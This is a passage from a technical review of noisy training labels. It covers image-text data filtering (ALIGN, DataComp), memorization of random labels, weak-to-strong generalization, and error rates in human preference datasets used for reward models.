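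To find out when quantity makes up for noise, Jia and colleagues trained the same model on the cleaned set and on random samples of their raw data. The table shows the percentage of times the model ranked the right caption or image first, and the percentage of times the most similar ImageNet training picture belonged to the right class.

| Training data | Caption for an image | Image for a caption | ImageNet class |
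|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned, 3 million | 18.9 | 15.5 | 48.7 |
| Raw, 3 million | 8.1 | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| Raw, 6 million | 15.8 | 11.9 | 47.9 |
| Raw, 12 million | 23.8 | 17.5 | 51.4 |
| Raw, 1.8 billion | 55.4 | 41.7 | 69.3 |

At equal size, models trained on the raw data scored less than half as well on the two matching tests as models trained on the cleaned data. With twice as much raw data they were still behind, and with four times as much they were ahead on all three tests. If scores rise steadily with each doubling, it takes between 2.3 and 3.1 raw pairs to match one cleaned pair, depending on the test. That is close to Krause and colleagues' rate for birds. The full raw set was 600 times as large as the cleaned one, far more than the roughly threefold size needed to match it.

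The rate also depends on the model. The one in the table was too large for the cleaned set and overfitted it, learning details of those examples that don't carry over to new ones. A smaller model trained on the cleaned set scored 22.1, 17.3 and 48.9 on the same tests. Training on the 12 million raw pairs gave scores only 1.7, 0.2 and 2.5 points higher than these, so part of the raw data's advantage at four times the size came from the choice of model. The smaller model gained little from very large raw datasets. It scored nearly as well when trained on a tenth of the 1.8 billion pairs as on all of them.

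### The return to filtering

ALIGN's results favored volume over cleaning, but cleaning soon took much less human work. Once CLIP existed, a program could use it to score how well each caption matched its image and discard the low-scoring pairs. Researchers then had to choose between training on a whole pool of raw data and training on only the best part of it.

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) set up a contest, *DataComp*, to answer this question. They collected 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Contestants chose which pairs to keep, then trained the same type of model with the same amount of computing. The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet and the average score over 38 tests at the largest scale, where every model processed 12.8 billion examples, counting repeats.

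| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 62.1 |
| Rules used for LAION-2B, a public dataset | 1.3 billion | 75.5 | 63.6 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4 | 65.0 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score, and similar to ImageNet pictures | 1.4 billion | 79.2 | 66.3 |

The best filter discarded 89 percent of the data and raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 points. Some of that gain probably came from choosing pictures that resemble ImageNet's, but the average over all 38 tests also rose by 4.2 points. Keeping a random part of the pool never helped, so the improvement came from which pairs the filter kept. With this amount of computing, 1.4 billion selected pairs gave better results than nine times as many unselected ones.

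Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, compared many models and found no correlation between how well they classified images and how well they filtered training data. A model with 30 percent lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's CLIP could select equally good training data. A filter's usefulness depended on the quality of the data it had learned from. Fang and colleagues trained filters on 10 million high-quality image-text pairs, then replaced increasing amounts of these with unfiltered web data. The filters' own ImageNet accuracy declined gradually, but after even a small replacement, the data they selected was only slightly better than unfiltered data.

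The researchers trained their best filter on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions. They used it to select about 15 percent of DataComp's pool, and a model trained on this selection reached 81.4 percent on ImageNet, 2.2 points above the previous best for that type of model. Training the filter took less than a fiftieth of the compute needed to train the final model. Clean data used to choose among weak examples can therefore be more useful than its share of the training set suggests. Researchers have extended this idea to preference data by learning a weight for each pair. But a filter needs cleaner data than an ordinary model does, and errors in that data affect every selection it makes.

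### Small clean sets lose value when repeated

DataComp fixed the computing budget at each scale, so it couldn't show what happens when training continues for longer and a small filtered set has to be repeated. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) compared training on all 128 million pairs in a pool with training on the 10 percent that passed LAION's filter. After 128 million training examples, the filtered data was ahead by 7.5 points on an average of 18 tests. After about 450 million, the unfiltered data was ahead. By then, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair three or four times.

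To predict where such reversals occur, they modeled a network's error after n new examples as

error = a × n^b + d

where d is the error that more data can't remove, a is a constant, and b is negative. The further b is below zero, the faster the error falls. They estimated b at −0.18 for the tenth of the pool with the highest quality scores and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. At those values, ten times as many new examples would cut the removable error by 34 percent with the best data and 21 percent with the fourth-best.

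When the examples repeat, b moves toward zero. After k repetitions it is

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of repetitions that halves it. After about four passes, the best tenth was helping less than the fourth-best tenth did on its first pass. To get the highest ImageNet accuracy from this pool, the model predicts that a developer should keep the best 10 percent for training runs of up to 100 million examples, the best 20 percent for runs of 100 to 350 million, and the best 30 percent for longer ones.

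The number of noisy examples needed to replace one clean example varies, even for one dataset and one model. A clean example is more useful than a noisy one at first, but once the model has trained on it many times, it can be less useful than a new noisy example. A larger noisy dataset can therefore help by adding new information, as well as by letting random errors cancel out.

These numbers may not apply to larger pools. Goyal and colleagues pointed out that this kind of training compares each pair with the others, so a pool ten times as large offers a hundred times as many comparisons and may lose its value more slowly when repeated. In DataComp, the best filtered set was still well ahead after about nine passes.

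### What 100 billion pairs added

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested the limits of training on unfiltered data. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs and removed only harmful images and personal information. They then trained models on the full set and on random samples of 1 and 10 billion pairs. Each model processed 100 billion examples, so the smallest sample was repeated 100 times.

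The table gives results for the largest model. The first three result columns show error rates in percent, including the rate for guessing where a photograph of a household item came from. The last column shows how often the model matched a random ImageNet picture with the word "male" rather than "female".

| Different pairs | ImageNet | Caption for an image | Place of origin | Prefers "male" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
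| 1 billion | 29.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 | 86.8 |
| 10 billion | 25.6 | 42.0 | 59.1 | 85.0 |
| 100 billion | 24.9 | 42.5 | 53.7 | 86.6 |

The last tenfold increase in data made no significant difference on standard tests, which mostly reflect Western countries. It clearly improved results on tests of cultural diversity, and rare languages gained more than common ones. Telugu makes up 0.036 percent of the data, or about 360,000 pairs in the smallest set and 36 million in the largest. A hundred times more data can take a subject this rare from almost no examples to a usable number.

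The preference for "male" did not shrink. Unlike a shortage of Telugu, it reflects a pattern that appears throughout web data, so a larger sample repeats it. The study is unusual in measuring both effects in the same models.

### What the filters remove

The DeepMind team also compared 5 billion English pairs selected by CLIP score with 5 billion chosen at random. The selected pairs gave better results on the Western tests and worse on the tests of cultural diversity. A second filter, which the team had trained on its own multilingual data, also gave worse results on cultural diversity.

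Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, examined which pairs DataComp's CLIP filter kept. The filter kept 30 percent of all pairs but 48 percent of English pairs, the highest rate for any language. It kept a smaller share of pairs from websites in non-Western countries and of pairs with words such as "gay" or "transgender" in their captions. In a sample of pictures with one face, those automatically labeled as men outnumbered those labeled as women by 42 percent before filtering and 64 percent afterward. Hong and colleagues called this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removed a larger share of data from groups that were already scarce.

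CLIP learned mainly from English captions, so it can give a low score to an accurate caption in Telugu. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) reports that English pairs increasingly dominate toward the top of the CLIP ranking. A filter can therefore remove many random mismatches but introduce a systematic error. The DeepMind team partly remedied this by repeating pairs in seven rare languages until each language made up 1 percent of the training data. This improved results in those languages but slightly lowered them in common ones.

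Developers have since looked for ways to clean data without losing so much of it. *LACON* (2026), a study of image generators, keeps almost all the raw data and gives the model each picture's quality score as an input, so that it can learn from poor pictures without imitating them when asked for a good one. *TuringViT* (2026) describes a system that discards poor images but keeps the others, replacing their alt text with captions that a model writes and checks. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) reports benefits on DataComp from favoring images and text that are likely to match while keeping the data diverse.

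### Unfiltered text for language models

Developers of language models usually filter even more strictly, and one well-known recipe keeps about 2 percent of Common Crawl's text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested whether such filtering is necessary when computing is plentiful, by training models on a sample of 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters and enough passes over the data did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the filtered versions.

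The researchers then added documents made of random letter strings, which did little harm to large models. Documents with their words in random order eventually helped, even when they outnumbered normal documents several times over. Mohri and colleagues suggest that these shuffled documents still show which words occur together, and that a large model can keep what it learns from them separate from what it learns from normal text.

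Despite these results, filtering still helps at ordinary training scales. The researchers project that, for all 240 trillion tokens in their Common Crawl collection, unfiltered text would outperform filtered text only at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports significantly better results on eight tests when models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens rather than on a random selection.

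The junk in these experiments was scrambled text, which looks different from a normal question, so a model can learn from it without changing how it answers normal questions. Mohri and colleagues expect real harm from text that looks normal but is wrong, such as when a model is trained on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough that it learns it as fact. They found little such text in Common Crawl. For astronomy questions from a standard test, an average of about two documents per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. A forum vote for a confident but false answer is closer to the Copenhagen example than to scrambled text, because the question and answer both look normal and only the label is wrong.

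## When models memorize wrong labels and when clean data corrects them

The same wrong labels can harm one training run and not another. Rolnick and colleagues' network still recognized 91 percent of handwritten digits after training on 100 random labels for every clean one. But a network that trains long enough on noisy labels can memorize them, reproducing the label of each training example without learning a rule that works on new examples.

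### Networks can store random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave all 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 random labels. A network with about 1.6 million parameters learned to reproduce every label, although the researchers had expected training to stall or slow down. It was right on 9.8 percent of test photographs, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, a larger network reproduced 95 percent of more than a million random labels. The researchers had not adjusted the training settings, and fitting random labels took only a small factor longer than fitting true ones.

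When the researchers randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and their errors on test pictures rose steadily with the share of random labels. Two standard precautions, weight decay (which penalizes large parameter values) and dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), did not reliably prevent memorization. With both in use, the ImageNet network still reproduced about 90 percent of its random labels.

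A network doesn't have to be very large to memorize labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labeling of n examples, where d is the number of values describing each example. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colors, so d is 3,072, and about 103,000 parameters are enough for all 50,000 pictures. The network in the experiment had 16 times as many. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that this result shows only that the size and design of deep networks don't explain when they generalize, not that they can't.

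### Common patterns come before exceptions

Networks trained on noisy labels can learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorize the wrong labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) showed this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* by randomizing between 20 and 80 percent of the labels in two image datasets and tracking accuracy during training. Accuracy on correctly labeled validation pictures peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones.

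The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains this order with the reason Rolnick and colleagues gave for their result: early in training, the adjustments from wrong labels largely cancel. Later, the network already predicts the correctly labeled pictures well, so they produce only small adjustments, and the largest ones come from the wrong labels. Each wrong label also stays the same on every pass over the data, so it pushes the network in the same direction each time. Zhang and colleagues' network began to fit random labels only after several passes.

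A network is therefore unlikely to memorize random errors if it makes few passes over the data and has too few parameters to store them. On a single pass, each wrong label affects one training step, and thousands of steps on other examples dilute its effect. Arpit and colleagues found that a network of fixed size took much longer to fit a noisy dataset when they added more examples, and they reasoned that with enough examples the network would run out of capacity. Correctly labeled examples use much less capacity, because one rule can cover many of them.

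The hashtag networks met both conditions. Mahajan and colleagues made only about two passes over their 3.5 billion images, compared with 120 in their schedule for a dataset the size of ImageNet. Their network had about 193 million parameters, or one for every 18 images, whereas Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 33 per image. Mahajan and colleagues said their networks were robust because they underfit, meaning they were too small for the data, but they also recommended larger networks, which could memorize more.

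Few passes is the safer of the two conditions to rely on, because smaller models did not handle noise better in the experiments below. In Arpit and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, larger networks got the best validation accuracy from noisy data, possibly because they could store the exceptions without disturbing the general pattern. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with random labels, there was no relationship between network size and validation accuracy. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, large language models handled junk text better than small ones did.

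Reward models are often trained for only a few passes over the data, but they often have enough parameters to memorize wrong labels. In the weak-to-strong experiments described below, OpenAI's researchers made a single pass over ChatGPT's comparison data. A reward model built from a language model with 7 billion parameters would have about a million parameters for each of HelpSteer2's 7,000 pairs, enough to memorize them if training continued.

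Neither condition protects against systematic errors. If annotators label black wolves as bears, the mistake is itself a common pattern, and a network can learn it on the first pass through the data without memorizing individual photographs.

### Mistakes from image searches

Zhang and Arpit both used random labels, which are easy to make but unlike real mistakes. To compare random labels with real mistakes, Jiang and colleagues collected about 213,000 pictures, mostly by searching Google Images for class names, and had three to five people judge whether each label was right. They replaced between 0 and 80 percent of the pictures in two clean datasets with wrongly labeled ones from the web. They also made versions of the datasets in which they changed the same shares of labels uniformly at random.

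One dataset, Mini-ImageNet, has 100 ordinary classes, and the other has 196 models of car. The table shows percent accuracy on clean test pictures when 40 percent of the training labels were wrong. "Best" is the highest accuracy during training, and "end" is the accuracy at the end of training, after up to 300 passes.

| Dataset and starting point | Flips, best | Flips, end | Web mistakes, best | Web mistakes, end |
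|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 56.9 | 43.5 | 64.5 | 54.7 |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | 81.6 | 61.0 | 80.7 | 74.0 |
| Cars, from scratch | 40.4 | 37.2 | 77.4 | 76.9 |
| Cars, pretrained | 69.3 | 56.8 | 82.2 | 81.4 |

In every row, web mistakes did less harm by the end of training, and stopping early helped less with them. On the pretrained car network, for example, accuracy fell 12.5 points from its peak with flips and 0.8 points with web mistakes. Jiang and colleagues took this as a sign that networks may not learn patterns before errors when the errors are real. The evidence fits equally well with the explanation that a network may lose little accuracy when it memorizes a mislabeled picture of a similar car.

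Real mistakes also depend on the individual picture. A Honda Civic looks like a Honda Accord from the side but not from the front, so most of the wrong labels are on side views. Methods designed for uniform flips worked less reliably on such errors, and the researchers' simplest advice was to start from a network pretrained on clean data. Pretraining raised the best accuracy in all four comparisons, by 29 points for cars with flipped labels. The Mini-ImageNet gains are partly an artifact, because its classes come from ImageNet and the network had already been trained on clean labels for them.

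### Mistakes by human annotators

In Jiang and colleagues' study, people checked the labels, but the mistakes came from a search engine. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, studied mistakes that people make. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, with three workers per picture. An individual worker's label was wrong about 18 percent of the time, and the majority label was wrong 9 percent of the time. The researchers also built a deliberately bad set that used a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one, which made 40 percent of its labels wrong.

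Each set has an artificial counterpart with the same rates of confusion between classes. If workers labeled a certain share of trucks as automobiles, the same share of trucks has that wrong label in the artificial set, but those trucks were chosen at random. The table shows the percent accuracy of the same type of network after ordinary training. With clean labels, the network reached 92.9 percent.

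| Labels | Share wrong | Human mistakes | Artificial mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 9% | 87.8 | 92.1 |
| One worker | 17% | 85.0 | 91.0 |
| Worst of three workers | 40% | 77.7 | 86.7 |

Human mistakes at a rate of 9 percent did more damage than artificial ones at 17 percent. The only difference between the two kinds was which pictures had the wrong labels. Wei and colleagues sorted the pictures in each class into five groups by appearance and found that the patterns of error differed between groups far more than chance would produce. Networks also memorized the human mistakes more easily than the artificial ones. The researchers think this is because people mislabel misleading or ambiguous pictures, so the mistakes follow features that a network can learn.

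All three workers rarely made the same mistake. They chose the same class for 60.3 percent of the pictures and the right class for 59.8 percent, so they agreed on a wrong class for only about 0.5 percent, or 240 pictures. Asking more people therefore helps with CIFAR-10, but it may not help with CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where one worker labeled each picture. The most common label there for pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong, and a majority vote over similar workers could make it even more common. Some of the other "mistakes" were reasonable answers, such as "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish that was officially labeled "flatfish".

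On CIFAR-100, with 40 percent of the labels wrong, the gap between human and artificial mistakes was only 1.2 points. Training methods designed for wrong labels also recovered much of the lost accuracy. One such method, DivideMix, picks out the examples whose labels look right and uses the others without relying on their labels. It reached 92.6 percent accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 set, 15 points more than ordinary training.

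Real mistakes did less harm than artificial ones in Jiang and colleagues' study but more harm in Wei and colleagues', probably mainly because the real mistakes were of different kinds. Many of the mislabeled web pictures in Jiang and colleagues' study showed something outside the dataset's classes, such as a fly labeled "ladybug". No test picture shows a fly, so learning to call flies ladybugs doesn't lower a network's test score. In CIFAR, a truck labeled "automobile" teaches the network to mislabel a kind of picture that is in the test. The artificial mistakes also differed, since Jiang and colleagues spread theirs evenly over all classes while Wei and colleagues copied the workers' confusions. Preference labels are closer to the CIFAR case, because a wrong label on a pair always favors the response that should have lost.

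### Clean data as a second safeguard

Most of the image studies also ended with training and testing on clean labels, which gave protection even if the errors weren't random. A wrong hashtag could make the features worse, but it never counted as a right answer in that final stage. Whisper had no such training stage, but its developers still needed reliable test sets to find the mislabeled Welsh data.

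Networks can learn useful features even from random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on new images with real labels. This pretraining helped or hurt later training, depending on the training settings. It could hurt because the later layers had specialized in the random labels. Replacing the last layer removes part of this specialization, and fine-tuning the whole network can correct more of it.

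For preferences, the nearest equivalent of this clean data is a small set of careful comparisons by trained annotators. A developer can train a model on forum votes first and then on these comparisons, which can correct errors that the annotators don't make. But if both forum users and annotators favor a confident tone, the second round of training reinforces that error. Even when the comparisons are free of the error, fine-tuning on them can fail to remove it, as a proof in the section on the growth of preference datasets shows.

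Testing has the same weakness, because developers usually test a reward model by how often it agrees with human choices on pairs it hasn't seen. Suppose 6 percent of the test pairs contain a confident false answer and a cautious true one, and labelers chose the false answer in 80 percent of them. A reward model that always prefers the false answer agrees with 80 percent of these labels, while one that always prefers the true answer agrees with 20 percent. If the two models do equally well on the other pairs, the worse model scores 3.6 percentage points higher on the whole test. Developers can check the answer itself when the task is a mathematics problem or a computer program, but many requests have no such check.

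### Learning from a weaker labeler

A strong pretrained model may need less correction, because it already knows much of what the labels are supposed to teach. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The small model is the teacher and the large one the student. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for the student's accuracy. Their measure of success was

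share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

In one of the smaller experiments, AlexNet labeled ImageNet pictures with 56.6 percent accuracy. A classifier trained on these labels, using features from a newer network trained without labels, reached 64.2 percent. With correct labels, it reached 74.9 percent. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore gave a 7.6-point improvement over AlexNet, or 42 percent of the 18.3-point improvement from training on correct labels.

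The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 text classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 percent when the teacher was only slightly weaker, but almost nothing with the weakest teachers. On predicting which ChatGPT responses people preferred, they usually recovered about 10 percent and almost never more than 20 percent. Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but the improvement was smallest on preference prediction, the task that matters most for reward models. That task's "correct" labels were human comparisons, so the experiment measured how well a student recovers human judgments, including any mistakes in them.

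When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on human comparisons often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had overfit to patterns in the teacher's labels, including systematic errors, rather than memorizing individual examples, since it had seen each one at most once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

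Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that fits its teacher's labels should imitate the teacher perfectly, and so recover none of the gap. This seems to conflict with the argument from precedent that more labels bring a model closer to the truth. Both can be right, because with unlimited data the random errors in the labels average out, but the student still learns the systematic ones.

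### Which mistakes the student copies

Burns and colleagues tested this difference on a set of science questions. The student was a simple classifier that used all the features of a language model. In the first version, the teacher used only some of those features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly, and it hardly improved on the teacher. In the second, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the teacher's, and the student was much more accurate than its labels. In the third, they added random flips to the first teacher's labels. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, which brought it back to roughly that teacher's original accuracy.

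They found the same on other text tasks, where every set of labels had the same error rate. Students quickly learned errors that fell on the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. In an extreme case, the researchers wrote the teacher's answer into each question, where it was trivial to copy, and the average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent.

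In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, even though they had more capacity to copy them. This is encouraging for preference data only if human mistakes are equally hard to imitate, which Burns and colleagues doubted. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a strong model may find it easy to predict what people will wrongly approve of. Human writing also contains many correct answers to the tasks in these experiments, which may have helped the students do better than they would on tasks that people can't do.

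One remedy was to train the student on a mix of the teacher's label and the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30 percent and the student's answer rounds to yes, an equal mix sets the target at 65 percent. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the recovered share on text tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. The method works when the student's initial answer is better than the teacher's label, but it can reinforce the student's mistakes otherwise. None of the methods came close to closing the gap for reward models.

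### Later explanations

Later work has mostly tried to explain when students outperform their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three earlier explanations: the student has more capacity, it trains under different constraints, or it stops before absorbing the teacher's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews theories in which the gain comes from the student's inability to fit the teacher's mistakes and grows as student and teacher disagree more. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the teacher's quality limits the student's and that the student shouldn't train for too long.

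*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that a student is more likely to outperform its teacher when it approximates an average over possible teachers instead of copying one. Averaging removes the quirks of individual teachers but keeps any bias they all share.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that directly imitating a weaker model holds a strong model back and damages its existing general abilities. It proposes training the strong model on the difference between two weak models, one better at the task than the other. This should cancel out mistakes that both weak models make equally, but not mistakes that the better one makes more often.

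*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines shared bias more directly, by studying teachers and training examples that both contain a misleading pattern, such as a link between the right answer and a demographic group. It proposes training the student on the teacher's labels, then retraining it on the examples where it is most confident, with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This method needs no clean labels, but it depends on the student being less confident where the bias has misled it. A reward model that has learned from thousands of consistent labels to favor confidently stated falsehoods may make this error with high confidence.

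## Which errors human preference labels contain

Reasonable raters can prefer different responses, so a preference label that most raters disagree with isn't necessarily wrong. Researchers therefore need to decide which labels are errors before sorting the errors into random and systematic ones.

### Disagreement that is not error

Suppose the prompt is "My knee hurts after running. What should I do?" Response A advises the user in three sentences to rest for a few days, ice the knee, and see a doctor if the pain lasts more than two weeks. Response B gives the same advice, then describes five possible causes and an exercise for each. Both responses are correct. One careful rater picks A because a person in pain wants to know what to do now. Another picks B because knowing the cause could prevent the next injury. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the same situation, in which one user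 prefers a detailed answer and another finds it too verbose.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) attributes this kind of disagreement to ambiguous wording, different interpretations and different values. Raters may also understand the instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). Each can be consistent, so retesting them wouldn't reveal the difference. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) treats such disagreement as a signal that would recur with other raters, and trains AI judges to predict the split in people's choices instead of a single winner.

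If 60 of 100 careful raters prefer B, the Bradley–Terry model represents this accurately as a score difference of 0.4. But each response gets only one score, so a system that always returns the higher-scoring response gives B to everyone, including the 40 percent who wanted A. Cleaner labels wouldn't solve this problem, because it comes from how the developer uses the labels.

A label can reasonably be called wrong if the rater would reverse it after reading both responses carefully and learning the relevant facts. By this standard, a vote for the claim that the sky is blue because it reflects the oceans is an error, but a vote for either knee response is not. A rater who picks a longer response because it covers more hasn't made an error, though one who picks it because it looks thorough, without reading it, may have.

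### How often raters agree

The simplest evidence of random error is how often two people choose the same response. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers and annotators agreed 63 percent of the time. Wu also recruited 50 people online to judge pairs from the dataset, and their choices matched its labels only 56.1 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choices.

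Experts may not agree much more often. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practicing lawyers to evaluate AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. The same model wrote every answer and was instructed to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. In direct comparisons, a lawyer's preferred quality level matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2 percent of the time. Different lawyers usually saw different answers written at the same levels, so differences between the answers probably caused some of the mismatches.

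If every disagreement came from independent random flips at the same rate r, two raters would agree whenever both were right or both were wrong:

agreement = (1 − r)² + r²

If researchers and annotators make independent errors at the same rate, agreement of 63 percent implies that each is wrong about 25 percent of the time, and a developer needs about four times as many labels as with clean ones. Agreement of 56.1 percent implies an error rate of about 33 percent and roughly eight times as many labels. A developer can afford the extra labels if they are cheap. If the researchers never made mistakes, 63 percent agreement would instead imply that the annotators are wrong 37 percent of the time.

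The calculation can overestimate the noise, because it counts legitimate disagreement as error. Raters comparing two equally good responses would agree 50 percent of the time even if nobody made a mistake. It can also underestimate the noise, because raters who make the same error agree with each other. Yang and colleagues warn that this can happen when raters rely on the same surface cues.

### When one rater gives different answers

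Comparing answers from the same rater removes differences in taste between people. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for cases where one person rated very similar items. In PRISM, which contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 19.9 percent of 683 cases. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

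In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were, and the scores for two prompts differed by at least 15 points in 35.7 percent of 673 cases. This figure overstates the inconsistency, because some of the prompts differed in harmfulness. When the researchers judged the two prompts equivalent, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of cases.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Leaving out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may be arithmetic, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, a developer can't assume that the inconsistent ratings scatter evenly around the consistent ones.

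Wu tested how firmly people hold their preferences. After choosing between two responses, participants had to explain their choice, but in a fifth of the trials the page showed them the response they had rejected and presented it as their choice. They failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps. This suggests that many of their preferences were weak, and a slight influence can change a weak preference. It doesn't mean that 91 percent of preference labels are wrong, because the participants had made their original choices freely.

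### Estimated noise in public datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives noise estimates for five public datasets, including HelpSteer (Nvidia's predecessor to HelpSteer2) and SHP (which derives its preferences from Reddit votes).

| Dataset | Who labeled it | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
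| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The researchers used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions. Usually, a classifier predicts the label of each example without having trained on that example, and Cleanlab flags the examples for which the classifier confidently predicts a different label. The estimated noise rate is the share of examples flagged.

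A flag means only that the label differs from the model's prediction, which may itself be wrong, so these percentages are not measured error rates. The program can also miss systematic errors. If raters regularly favor long responses, a classifier trained on their choices will predict the same preference, and the program will not flag those labels.

Label format may explain part of the large differences between the datasets. Pan and colleagues' approach evaluates each response separately, but HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses won. The winner of a weak pair can be worse than the loser of a strong pair, so a model that sees one response at a time may contradict many correct labels. HelpSteer's annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and that score is easier to predict from the response alone than whether the response won a comparison.

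Other evidence suggests caution about the two high estimates. The 39 percent estimate for HH-RLHF is slightly above 37 percent, the highest error rate consistent with its agreement rate if the errors are independent. If 47.8 percent of SHP's labels were random flips, a developer would need about 500 times as many SHP labels as clean ones. The estimates are more useful for deciding which labels to inspect than for calculating how many to buy.

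### What happens when researchers corrupt the labels

Researchers can get around not knowing which labels are wrong by adding errors themselves. Wu randomly swapped the winner and loser in a share of HH-RLHF pairs, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the result. Swapping 10 percent of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score difference between winners and losers shrank faster, halving when 16 percent of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one. This fits the theory that random flips make preferences look weaker long before they reverse the ranking.

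The harm also depended on which pairs had the wrong labels. Swapping the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30 percent with the largest differences left it mostly intact. This is discouraging because raters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) corrupted preference labels in HelpSteer2, which also record how strong each preference is. The labels run from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (it is much better). In one test the researchers moved labels by one level, and in another they replaced them with random levels. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

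| Labels changed | Moved one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one level did no measurable harm. Afsharrad and colleagues call this "systematic shift noise", but each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors were random. The errors never reversed a preference, since a label of +1 became either 0 (a tie) or +2. The test therefore shows that a reward model can tolerate mistakes about how much better a response is, but it doesn't cover mistakes about which response is better.

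Replacing half the labels with random ones reverses only about 21 percent of the preferences, because a label drawn at random from the seven preference levels favors the wrong response three times in seven.

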